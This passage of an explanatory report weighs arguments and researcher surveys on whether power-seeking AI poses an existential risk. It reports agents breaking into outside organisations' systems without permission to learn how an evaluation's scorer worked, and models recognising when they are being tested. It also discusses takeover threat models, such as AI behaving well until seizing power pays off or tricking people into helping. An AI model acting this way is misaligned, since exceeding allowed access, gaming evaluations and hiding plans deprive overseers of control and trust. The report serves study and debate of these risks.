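Carlsmith called his 5% estimate unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. His original numbers give nearly the same result if one treats the first two premises as certain, which is more reasonable now that companies compete to sell agents that plan and act.

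In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), Carlsmith gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology would destroy humanity's future. His estimate has no deadline, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. He also wrote that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The best plan he knew of was to get lucky or to have weaker AI systems solve alignment quickly, while people found it increasingly hard to check their work.

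He gives his fifth premise a fairly low probability because he expects people to respond to accidents. Nuclear accidents led some countries to use less nuclear power, for example, and scientists have refrained from cloning humans. But people might not have time to respond if AI improves very quickly, and careful companies might lose to careless ones. Some systems might also behave well for years, until seizing power was worth the risk of getting caught.

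In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objects that splitting the risk up this way may lead people to underestimate it. Carlsmith lists things that must all happen for a catastrophe, and each extra item lowers the estimated probability. Lifland would rather ask what must happen for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely. If that required three things, each with an 80% chance, the chance of safety would be only 51%. Neither framing is neutral, so it's useful to try both.

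### Does intelligence lead to power-seeking?

Carlsmith's third and fourth premises depend heavily on an idea called instrumental convergence. Money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals might all seek them. A system trying to cure cancer can't do so if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this idea is much weaker than it looks. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

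- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would therefore seek some power.
- They would seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its own.

The argument depends on the third claim, not just the first, which is easy to accept. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

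In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing. They considered an agent that moves between states of the world, each with a score given by a reward function *R*. They defined the power of a state *s* as:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here *V* is the total score that a perfect agent would collect starting from *s*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later scores count for less. The formula subtracts the score of *s* because the agent can no longer change it. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite. A state has a lot of power if agents with many different rewards could do well from it. Turner and colleagues proved that a state with more options has at least as much power as one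 with fewer, for most ways of shuffling the scores among the states.

A simplified example shows why this might be worrying. Suppose an agent can shut down, enter a room with two possible final states, or enter another with three. If the six final states, including shutdown, are randomly assigned different scores, shutdown has a one in six chance of scoring highest. An agent that seeks the highest score therefore has a five in six chance of avoiding shutdown.

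In reply, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 95 states and the two rooms still have five, the same reasoning implies that 95% of agents would choose to count sheep forever. If that were true, developers would have an easy way to make AI safe. But a sensible agent would presumably notice that the sheep-counting states are much alike, in which case we could predict little about its choice from the number of states.

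More importantly, nobody creates an agent by shuffling its values. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. He reports that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow also argues that showing AI systems would seek power dangerously requires further assumptions about what they want. Gallow adds that disempowering people might even remove options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

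Thorstad and Gallow make a good case that dangerous power-seeking doesn't follow from intelligence alone. But power-seeking could still be likely if training tends to produce the wrong goals.

### What goals does training produce?

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the danger lies in the plans themselves that a very capable system would make. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), he imagines choosing at random from all the plans that would succeed at something extremely difficult, such as building a fast computer emulation of a human brain. He argues that most of them would involve gathering resources and removing threats, and that carrying one out would very probably kill everybody, even if the plan came with no agent attached. He thinks current training methods produce systems that are closer to randomly chosen plans than to a civilisation of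 brilliant humans. Thorstad would reject this comparison because training selects for some plans and against others.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain why that selection might not help. Developers reward good behaviour, but training strengthens whatever inside the system produced it, which may not be the goal they intended. Similarly, evolution favoured people who ate enough calories, but it gave them a taste for sweetness. Their ancestors couldn't get sweetness without calories, but people later invented sweeteners with almost none. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to have far more new options than people do, so it could pursue things that barely resemble what its developers wanted.

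Researchers have seen small failures of this kind. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to collect keys and open chests with them. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. He thinks language models are much less likely to make such mistakes, because they understand what people value. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to help find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons.

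That isn't very reassuring. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligent AI would understand human morality but doubt that it would care. A model's answer to a question about a hypothetical case is also weak evidence of what it would do during a long, difficult task.

Grace's better reply is that training might get an AI's values close enough to human ones. People's values already differ somewhat, and most people don't regard that as a catastrophe. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human values are fragile. For instance, an AI that had all of them except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with a single pleasant moment, repeated endlessly. Grace compares missing one value to leaving the nose off a drawing of a face. A child drawing from memory might do that, but a system that has learned from many photographs almost never does.

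The comparison with a face generator works best for an AI that behaves much as people do in familiar situations. A face generator only has to produce typical faces, but an AI that searches very hard for the best outcome may find one unlike anything in its training. Developers would have had no chance to notice what the AI got wrong about such outcomes.

Grace doubts that most AI systems would search that hard, though. A system might run a business the way a good manager would, without pursuing every possible way to increase profits. Customers have reason to prefer such a system if more ruthless ones tend to cause damage. Many systems might also have only short-term goals, which would give them little reason to gather resources first, just as someone trying to win their current chess game has little reason to raise money for lessons.

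### The break-ins of 2026

There is some evidence about what advanced agents do when nobody stops them. In 2026, agents from at least two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission. METR investigated a case involving hundreds of OpenAI's agents during a cybersecurity evaluation. It reported in August that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

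This is evidence against the hope that agents will stick to the methods their users expect. It also fits Yudkowsky and Soares's account fairly well, because agents trained to get high scores might become interested in scoring itself. And it shows that many agents can work together on something nobody asked them to do, which makes the point about coordination less speculative.

But an interest in how a test works is very different from a wish to take control of the world. The agents were doing security tasks, so they may have been more inclined to break into things than agents doing other work. Investigators also have to infer motives largely from what agents write and do, and an agent's written reasoning may not reflect why it acts. A system with a long-term plan would have good reason to hide it, but if every innocent explanation is treated as possible concealment, no investigation could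 count against the theory.

The break-ins are therefore much better evidence of unauthorised behaviour than of a general drive towards power. But they suggest that a system could cause serious harm without such a drive, if it were capable enough and gave too little weight to anything besides its task.

### Could they win?

Bensinger thinks that automating science would be enough to give machines decisive power. Like Byrnes, he points out that people can do science although their brains didn't evolve for it. People are also bad at some of the basics, such as holding more than a few things in mind or multiplying large numbers in their heads. Go programs went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the best within about a year, and he expects something similar in science. Carlsmith thinks people might contain a series of increasingly serious incidents, but if Bensinger is right,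 there might be little time between the first serious incident and the last.

Bensinger quotes Soares, who wrote in 2021 that AI able to program and prove theorems well would be very close to full AGI. Models have since proved new theorems, but evaluators still found their research judgement poor. The gap between these skills and full AGI therefore looks wider than Soares suggested, though it could still close quickly.

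Grace doubts that intelligence brings so much power. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, because his society has accumulated knowledge and ways of cooperating. Very intelligent people today don't rule everyone else either. By her rough figures, an American with an IQ of 130 earns only $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than someone of average intelligence.

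This is a good reason not to fear a lone machine that is slightly cleverer than a person, but a weaker reason not to fear thousands of copies that have read most of what people have written. Grace herself expects AI systems to be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. Her stronger point is that society may not give them money, legal rights or positions of authority, and that their owners may keep whatever they earn. That could slow them down a lot, but only if people keep withholding those things when companies could profit by granting them.

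Grace also points out that much of the argument would apply to corporations. They are more capable than any individual, their goals differ from what is good for humanity, and they seek power, yet people mostly keep them under control. One reply is that corporations are made of people, who can refuse orders, report crimes or quit. Grace accepts that this might be the relevant difference, but says the argument should then rely on it explicitly. The argument described in this report does, because automating thought would remove those people.

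Even a very capable system would have to act in the physical world. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News in September 2026, several experts discussed how AI could kill everyone. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, argued that designing a deadly pathogen would be very different from making one. He compared the work to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece can make the whole thing collapse. If it were easy, he said, drug design would be easy too. He also noted that chemical weapons are rare even though information about them is public, because laws and supply controls work.

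Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that a sufficiently clever AI could trick a person into helping, and Soares suggested that it might use an automated laboratory. Either method might give software access to the physical world, but neither addresses Xing's point that the work itself usually fails. A superintelligent system might fail less often, but nobody knows how much less. Soares thinks the details hardly matter, because such a system would come up with strategies that people can't imagine. Xing calls this kind of argument "handwaving". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, similarly objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable.

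It can be reasonable to predict who will win without knowing how. Almost anyone can predict that a top Go program will beat them, even if they can't guess its moves. But the program starts from an equal position and has every move it needs, whereas an AI trying to take control might not. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* points out that a data centre in the middle of the Amazon rainforest couldn't do much, however intelligent its software. It also argues that AI could be dangerous without advanced nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement or superhuman powers of persuasion. An AI with a hostile goal would still have speed, an excellent memory and better planning, and it could do a great deal over the internet while posing as a human.

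Xing's objection therefore applies mainly to sudden extinction caused by a system that starts with nothing. Disempowering people wouldn't require killing them all, and the objection is weaker against AI systems that already run factories and laboratories, or that gain influence peacefully by selling useful services, which Carlsmith also considers possible.

The physical obstacles could also deter AI systems from attempting a takeover. Grace argues that taking over the world would take so much effort and so many resources that it would be a ridiculous way to pursue almost any human goal, and that it might be a poor strategy for many AI systems too. Nintil's essay adds that the odds of AI winning aren't fixed, and that making society harder to attack might be easier than solving alignment. If so, strengthening the controls that Xing describes would make a takeover less likely to succeed and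 worth attempting for fewer goals.

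## What surveys of AI researchers show

Most AI researchers think advanced AI is more likely to turn out well than badly, but in a 2023 survey, a typical researcher also gave it about a 5% chance of causing human extinction or something similarly bad. Researchers disagree too widely for any single number to represent them well, and small changes in a question's wording can change their answers a lot. The surveys are therefore better evidence of how researchers see the danger than of how large it is.

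### Support for slowing down

In the newest survey, slightly more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or suspend development of the most advanced AI systems. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people online between 1 and 9 October 2026, all of whom had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 39.2% wanted to slow development, 15.7% to suspend it temporarily, and 25.5% to keep the current pace. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, sees the survey as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

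The sample is too small to show that most researchers want to slow or suspend development. About 56 people favoured doing so. Even if Cybernews had picked its respondents at random, the 95% margin of error would be about plus or minus 10 points, so the true share could be between 45% and 65%. Playtech gives no response rate, and people who were already worried may have been keener to answer. The survey also took place while warnings from current and former employees of AI companies were getting a lot of publicity.

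Support for slowing down was lower in October 2023, when the research group AI Impacts asked a much larger sample what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. Opinion may well have shifted since then, but the two questions are also different. Someone might feel happier about slower progress without thinking that anyone should try to bring it about.

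In one 2025 survey, 40% of researchers thought AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% thought it should (Tech Brew, 2025). In another survey that year, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), about 70% opposed halting research on AGI until people could fully control it. These results are compatible, because many researchers probably oppose both rushing development and halting it.

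The Cybernews respondents also chose what they saw as the greatest risk from AI over the next ten years. The most common answer was misuse by people (37.9%), followed by structural effects, such as economic disruption and the concentration of power (28.2%), and AI systems that pursue goals their designers didn't intend (20.4%). The last two answers are closest to the two versions of step 4, in which people lose their place peacefully or machines take control. Almost half of the respondents were therefore most worried about something like step 4, though few of them may have had extinction in mind. Over the long term, 48.5% of respondents expected AI's effect on humanity to be good, and 9.7% expected it to be extremely bad.

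### How likely researchers think extinction is

The 2023 survey covers extinction in much more detail. AI Impacts invited people who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and offered them $50 to take part. The invitations reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) responded.

The surveyors asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would wipe out humanity or disempower it just as permanently and severely. They also wrote two variants and gave each respondent one of the three versions at random:

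| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. For example, if five people answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 53%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.2%. The median describes a typical researcher's answer, while the mean also reflects how high the highest answers were.

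A separate question asked all respondents to assume that machines able to do all human work will exist, and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

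The extinction questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, so the answers don't show which outcome researchers expect. A researcher who agrees with *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence without violence might give the same 20% as one who expects machines to kill everybody.

Earlier surveys found similar or lower levels of concern. Of 2,652 researchers, 524 answered a 2019 survey that offered the same five outcomes, and they gave the extremely bad one a median probability of 2%. In a 2022 survey, 36% of 327 language-technology researchers agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only about 5% of the researchers that survey targeted took part.

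The 2023 survey also covered some of the argument's individual steps. It listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, and the typical respondent gave each at least an even chance, except for taking actions to attain power. That suggests many researchers share some of Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking. But 54% thought that AI doing exactly what people ask for, rather than what they want, was a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. Most didn't think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems, although 70% wanted society to prioritize safety research more.

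### Why 5% and 3% measure different things

A University College London survey seems to contradict these results. Its researchers asked people working on AI in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and 3,718 answered. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that only about 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the impact on jobs. She concludes that the researchers' worries are much more immediate than the headlines about extinction suggest.

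The 3% is a share of people, whereas the 5% in the AI Impacts survey is a probability, so neither can be worked out from the other. If 100 researchers each thought AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction and was almost certain to spread misinformation, all of them might say misinformation worried them most, and the share naming extinction would be 0%. If instead three of them were certain of extinction and the other 97 thought it impossible, the share would be 3%, but the median probability would be 0%.

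Karanam is right that extinction isn't most researchers' greatest worry. But her results don't show that the others are unconcerned about it, since respondents gave only their greatest worry. None of the worries was very common. Malicious use got only about three times as many mentions as existential risk, and 1.4% of respondents said that nothing worried them.

The 3% also depends on how the coders sorted the answers. They counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together the four categories make up as much as 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. The true figure could be lower, because the coders put some answers in more than one category. (All the percentages in the table add up to about 137%.)

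Researchers express much more concern when surveys ask about one scenario at a time. In the 2023 survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, and 47% thought the same about the possibility that automation would leave most people economically powerless. Each of the eleven scenarios drew this level of concern from more than 30% of respondents.

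The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar problem with shares and probabilities in 2025. It asked LEAP, its panel of AI experts, to predict what percentage of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%. The institute's report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, but the institute changed the wording after critics objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who was sure progress would be slow, but expected 23% of the panel to misjudge it, would also have answered 23%. A critic also complained that the slowest of the three scenarios offered already described something close to AGI.

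### When researchers expect machines to match people

Researchers' forecasts for human-level AI moved much closer after ChatGPT came out. AI Impacts asks researchers when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This includes physical work, so the definition is stricter than most definitions of AGI. The combined forecast in 2016 was a 50% chance by 2061, and in 2022 it was 50% by 2060. In 2023 it was 50% by 2047 and 10% by 2027.

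But the 2047 forecast is close to a much older one. Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The typical respondent expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence between 2040 and 2050, and a nine in ten chance by 2075.

In the Cybernews survey, 22.3% of respondents thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. In total, about two thirds thought it had arrived or expected it within five years. Much of the difference from 2047 probably comes from the definition, because Cybernews asked only about a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. But some of it is probably a change of opinion after three years of rapid progress in AI.

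The 2023 survey also covered step 3, in which AI systems speed up AI research. It asked about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in less than five years. The typical respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median estimates were lower for the first two years after high-level machine intelligence, at 20% for a dramatic acceleration in technological progress worldwide and 10% for AI that is vastly better than people at every profession. For the first 30 years, they rose to 80% and 60%. The typical researcher expected something like superintelligence eventually but thought it was unlikely to arrive suddenly.

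Researchers have not been very good at predicting the order in which machines would acquire skills. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. In 2025, Sarma and colleagues report, a quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 81%. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of these problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations. Nobody can score these forecasts exactly yet, because the surveyors asked about solving such a problem without further human input and mathematicians are still checking much of OpenAI's work. Even so, the models already do much more mathematics than most researchers expected by now. That is a reason to give the later dates less weight, but not necessarily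 to accept the higher estimates of extinction risk, which also depend on what happens when machines use these abilities.

### Inconsistent answers

Rewording the questions changes the forecasts a great deal. AI Impacts asked some of the 2023 respondents about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This is nearly the same as high-level machine intelligence, which is defined by tasks instead of occupations, but the combined forecast gave full automation an even chance only by 2116, 69 years later.

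One possible explanation is that people think more concretely about occupations. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Another difference is that only the question about tasks told them to assume that human scientific activity would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but it isn't a chance result, since it has been more than sixty years in all three of the surveys they compare.

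Answers to the question about tasks also differed widely depending on how it was asked. Half the respondents were given a set of future years and estimated how likely the milestone was by each of them. The other half were given a set of probabilities and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The first half put an even chance 34 years away, and the second half put it 17 years away.

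The extinction answers are inconsistent too. Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is also extinction caused by AI, so the second version in the table above can't be more likely than the first. Yet its median was 10%, against 5% for the first. Different people answered the two versions, but random assignment should have made the groups similar. Mentioning a loss of control probably made the danger easier to imagine.

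The public is even more sensitive to wording. In 2022 Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates to estimate the existential risk from AI, using different versions of the question. When the question included the odds of some unlikely events as examples, the estimates fell by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers are more used to numbers and know the subject better, so they may be less easily swayed, but nobody has shown that they are immune.

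Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the framing effects are evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, and they deliberately vary the wording to measure how much it matters. They argue that researchers still know the technology well, and that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate. Averaging helps if people's errors are independent and cancel out, but not if a particular wording pushes everybody the same way. The typical researcher's 5% is therefore too rough to distinguish reliably from 2% or 10%. The surveys are more reliable evidence that a large share of the field doesn't dismiss the danger, because every version of the extinction question produced that result.

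### Who answers

About 85% of the people who received the 2023 survey didn't take part, and they might be less worried than those who did. Suppose their average estimate of extinction would have been 5%. Then the average for everybody would be:

$$0.15\times16.2\%+0.85\times5\%\approx7\%$$

AI Impacts tried to prevent this kind of bias. The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the payment gave people with no interest in AI risk a reason to respond. The surveyors also looked up public information about random samples of 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. The two groups were broadly similar, but people working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part. Most of these characteristics weren't clearly connected to the answers about advanced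 AI.

The comparison can't rule out a difference in opinion between people with similar careers. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. But only 10.3% said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of machines smarter than people, so people preoccupied with the risk can't have made up most of the sample. That eases the concern about bias, but it also means that most of the estimates came from people who hadn't studied the question closely. In another survey of AI experts, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence.

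Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined an invitation to take the 2023 survey. He objected that many of its questions came from the perspective of people who worry about AI causing doom, and was unhappy with its emphasis on high-level machine intelligence. If other researchers refused for the same reasons, the results would overstate how worried the field is.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published before the results of a fourth survey, from 2024, responds to this and other criticism by explaining the method in more detail. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, thinks people underestimate their credibility because of misunderstandings. Recipients knew little about the content beforehand, so most of those who ignored the invitation can't have been reacting to the questions, though some had seen earlier versions. The survey also asked about ordinary harms such as bias and misinformation,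 and about both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

Dietterich has a stronger case about the question on long-run outcomes, where respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. A researcher who saw a 50% chance of it ever existing, and a 5% chance that it would then be extremely bad, would put the overall risk at 2.5%. But the extinction questions didn't include that assumption, and their mean answers were higher, so the assumption doesn't explain why researchers' estimates are as high as they are.

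Other groups have given very different answers:

| Group | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same study | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
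| Audience at a Harvard event | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% |

The safety leaders were attendees at a conference on existential risk who agreed to share their answers publicly. People rarely spend their careers on a danger they consider negligible, so a high figure was to be expected. The Harvard figure comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted its question from the 2023 survey. The audience answered before the event began, so the speakers hadn't yet influenced them. The paper attributes the large gap between the audience and AI researchers partly to the audience having chosen to attend an event about the risk.

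Selection can also work in the other direction. People who think AI is likely to cause a disaster may avoid working on it, and those who stay have careers that depend on its success. The superforecasters have less of a personal stake and a better record on short-term questions, but they know less about AI, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinction. Their question also left out disempowerment, so their estimates differ from the AI researchers' partly because the two groups were estimating different things.

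### The simple route

No survey seems to have asked researchers directly whether the route to AGI is simpler than most people expect. The closest questions are about current methods. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the AAAI surveyed 475 people, of whom 67% worked in academia and 53% in North America. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025) reported that many researchers regarded AI companies' confident predictions as marketing.

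Cybernews asked a similar question a year and a half later. Of its respondents, 52.4% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% thought current methods might be enough, and 19.4% thought they were enough. This looks like growing confidence in current methods, but the samples and wording differ too much to be sure. Some respondents also seem to have answered carelessly, or to have had different ideas of AGI in mind from one question to the next, since more said that AGI already existed (22.3%) than that current methods were enough to reach it.

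Neither result is evidence against a simple route. Byrnes would say a breakthrough is necessary, but he expects it to be a fairly compact algorithm that runs on a handful of chips. Someone else might give the same answer because they think intelligence depends on many mechanisms that nobody understands yet. People who trust current methods could also disagree about simplicity, depending on whether they had in mind the short code or the expensive training.

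Early dates for AGI don't settle the question either. Researchers might expect AGI soon because they think little is left to discover, or because they expect companies to spend enough money to solve even a difficult problem. To find out, surveyors would have to ask how many major discoveries remain, how much computation a human-level system would need once somebody knew how to build it, and whether a small group could build one. The answers to the last two questions would matter most to a government considering Aguirre's limits on computation.

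## How researchers respond to the arguments

Several studies have asked researchers and forecasters which parts of the argument they accept, because an estimate of extinction risk doesn't show this. Most participants accept that machines will eventually match human thinking, and many think the worry about AI goals is at least partly sound. They disagree much more about how soon the danger could arrive and whether people could stay in control. Reading and debating the arguments changed participants' estimates of the risk only slightly in the studies that measured this.

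### Interviews with 97 researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences. This was months before ChatGPT came out, so the interviews are better evidence of which objections come naturally to researchers than of what they think now. The invitations didn't mention AI safety, but Gates later wrote that the low response rate biased the sample towards friendly people.

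About 75% of the interviewees said at some point that very general AI, perhaps able to do every human job, would arrive eventually. A third of those put it within 50 years. Another 22% thought it would never arrive, most often because they couldn't see how current progress would lead to it. That is a doubt about how such AI would be developed, though their conclusion seems to reject step 1 of the argument, which holds that a machine can carry out human thought.

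Gates then asked about the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 people who responded, 55 called the claim valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 said both. The common objections were:

- Developers will solve such problems in the normal course of building AI.
- People will test systems and add safeguards before releasing them.
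- Nobody will give an AI system an objective that leads to dangerous behaviour.
- Alignment doesn't have to be perfect.
- Humans also fail to do what other people intend, and society copes.

The objections about testing and objectives look weaker now than they did in 2022. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Coxon, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, regards it as routine for models to recognise when someone is testing them. If he is right, good behaviour in a test is less reassuring. OpenAI's agents also broke into an outside company during a test, although nobody had given them that objective. The objection about perfection has held up better. It resembles Katja Grace's argument that training might get an AI's values close enough to human ones, though nobody knows how close they would need to be.

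Only 41% of the interviewees had heard of AI alignment, and those who had were just slightly more likely than the others to accept the argument. Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These figures are rough because Gates tended to skip some questions with people who rejected the arguments, to avoid frustrating them, and because one person sorted most of the answers into categories.

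### Which explanations persuade people

Later in 2022, Gates and Collin Burns showed about 28 machine-learning researchers eight introductions to AI safety and asked how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each one. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* ranks a series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt first and a talk by Carlsmith on power-seeking AI last. The participants tended to dislike philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear, and wanted empirical evidence and the views of AI researchers.

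The ranking doesn't show which text would change a sceptic's mind. Commenters on a copy of *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely discuss existential risk. Readers may have agreed with the posts because they make only modest claims. The readers also knew who had written each piece, so they may partly have been rating the authors.

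*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closer to measuring persuasion. Field surveyed 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning and randomly assigned each one of four short readings. One was an ordinary news article about AI misuse that didn't mention AGI or extinction. The respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people completed the second rating, or about 22 per reading, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

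A live event had a larger effect on a very different group. At Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, then spent 35 minutes answering objections and questions from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 89 people answered a survey both before and after. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, although 54 of them didn't change their answer. Nine of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs.

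Soares and Kestin wrote the paper themselves, and people who have just heard a speaker warn of extinction may feel some pressure to agree. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers. The event is therefore evidence that a talk can change interested newcomers' views, but we can learn very little from it about AI researchers.

### Are sceptics just unfamiliar with the arguments?

Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. In his survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to consider catastrophic risks overstated. (Field's abstract says that 21% had heard of the term, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

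The correlation was only −0.23, though, so familiarity with the term accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in people's answers (0.23 squared). Some of that 5% may come from the ten or so AI safety researchers in the sample, who know the vocabulary and are worried. People may also learn the vocabulary because they are already worried. And 51% of all respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, so many of them must have accepted something like the idea without knowing its name.

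Field's results are more useful for finding out which claims people reject. The last three columns of this table show average answers, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement:

| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
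| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

Apart from the general statement in the last row, safety researchers differ most from the others over the off switch, which matters for step 5, the claim that nobody can undo the result. They differ less over whether AI will have goals of its own. These findings are tentative because there were only about ten safety researchers, most of them recruited through one fellowship in Cambridge. Despite these differences, 77% of all respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

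### Eight weeks of argument

If scepticism were mainly due to unfamiliarity, a long discussion should reduce it. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating, with a median of 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the worried group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, gives the median estimates of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100:

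| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% |

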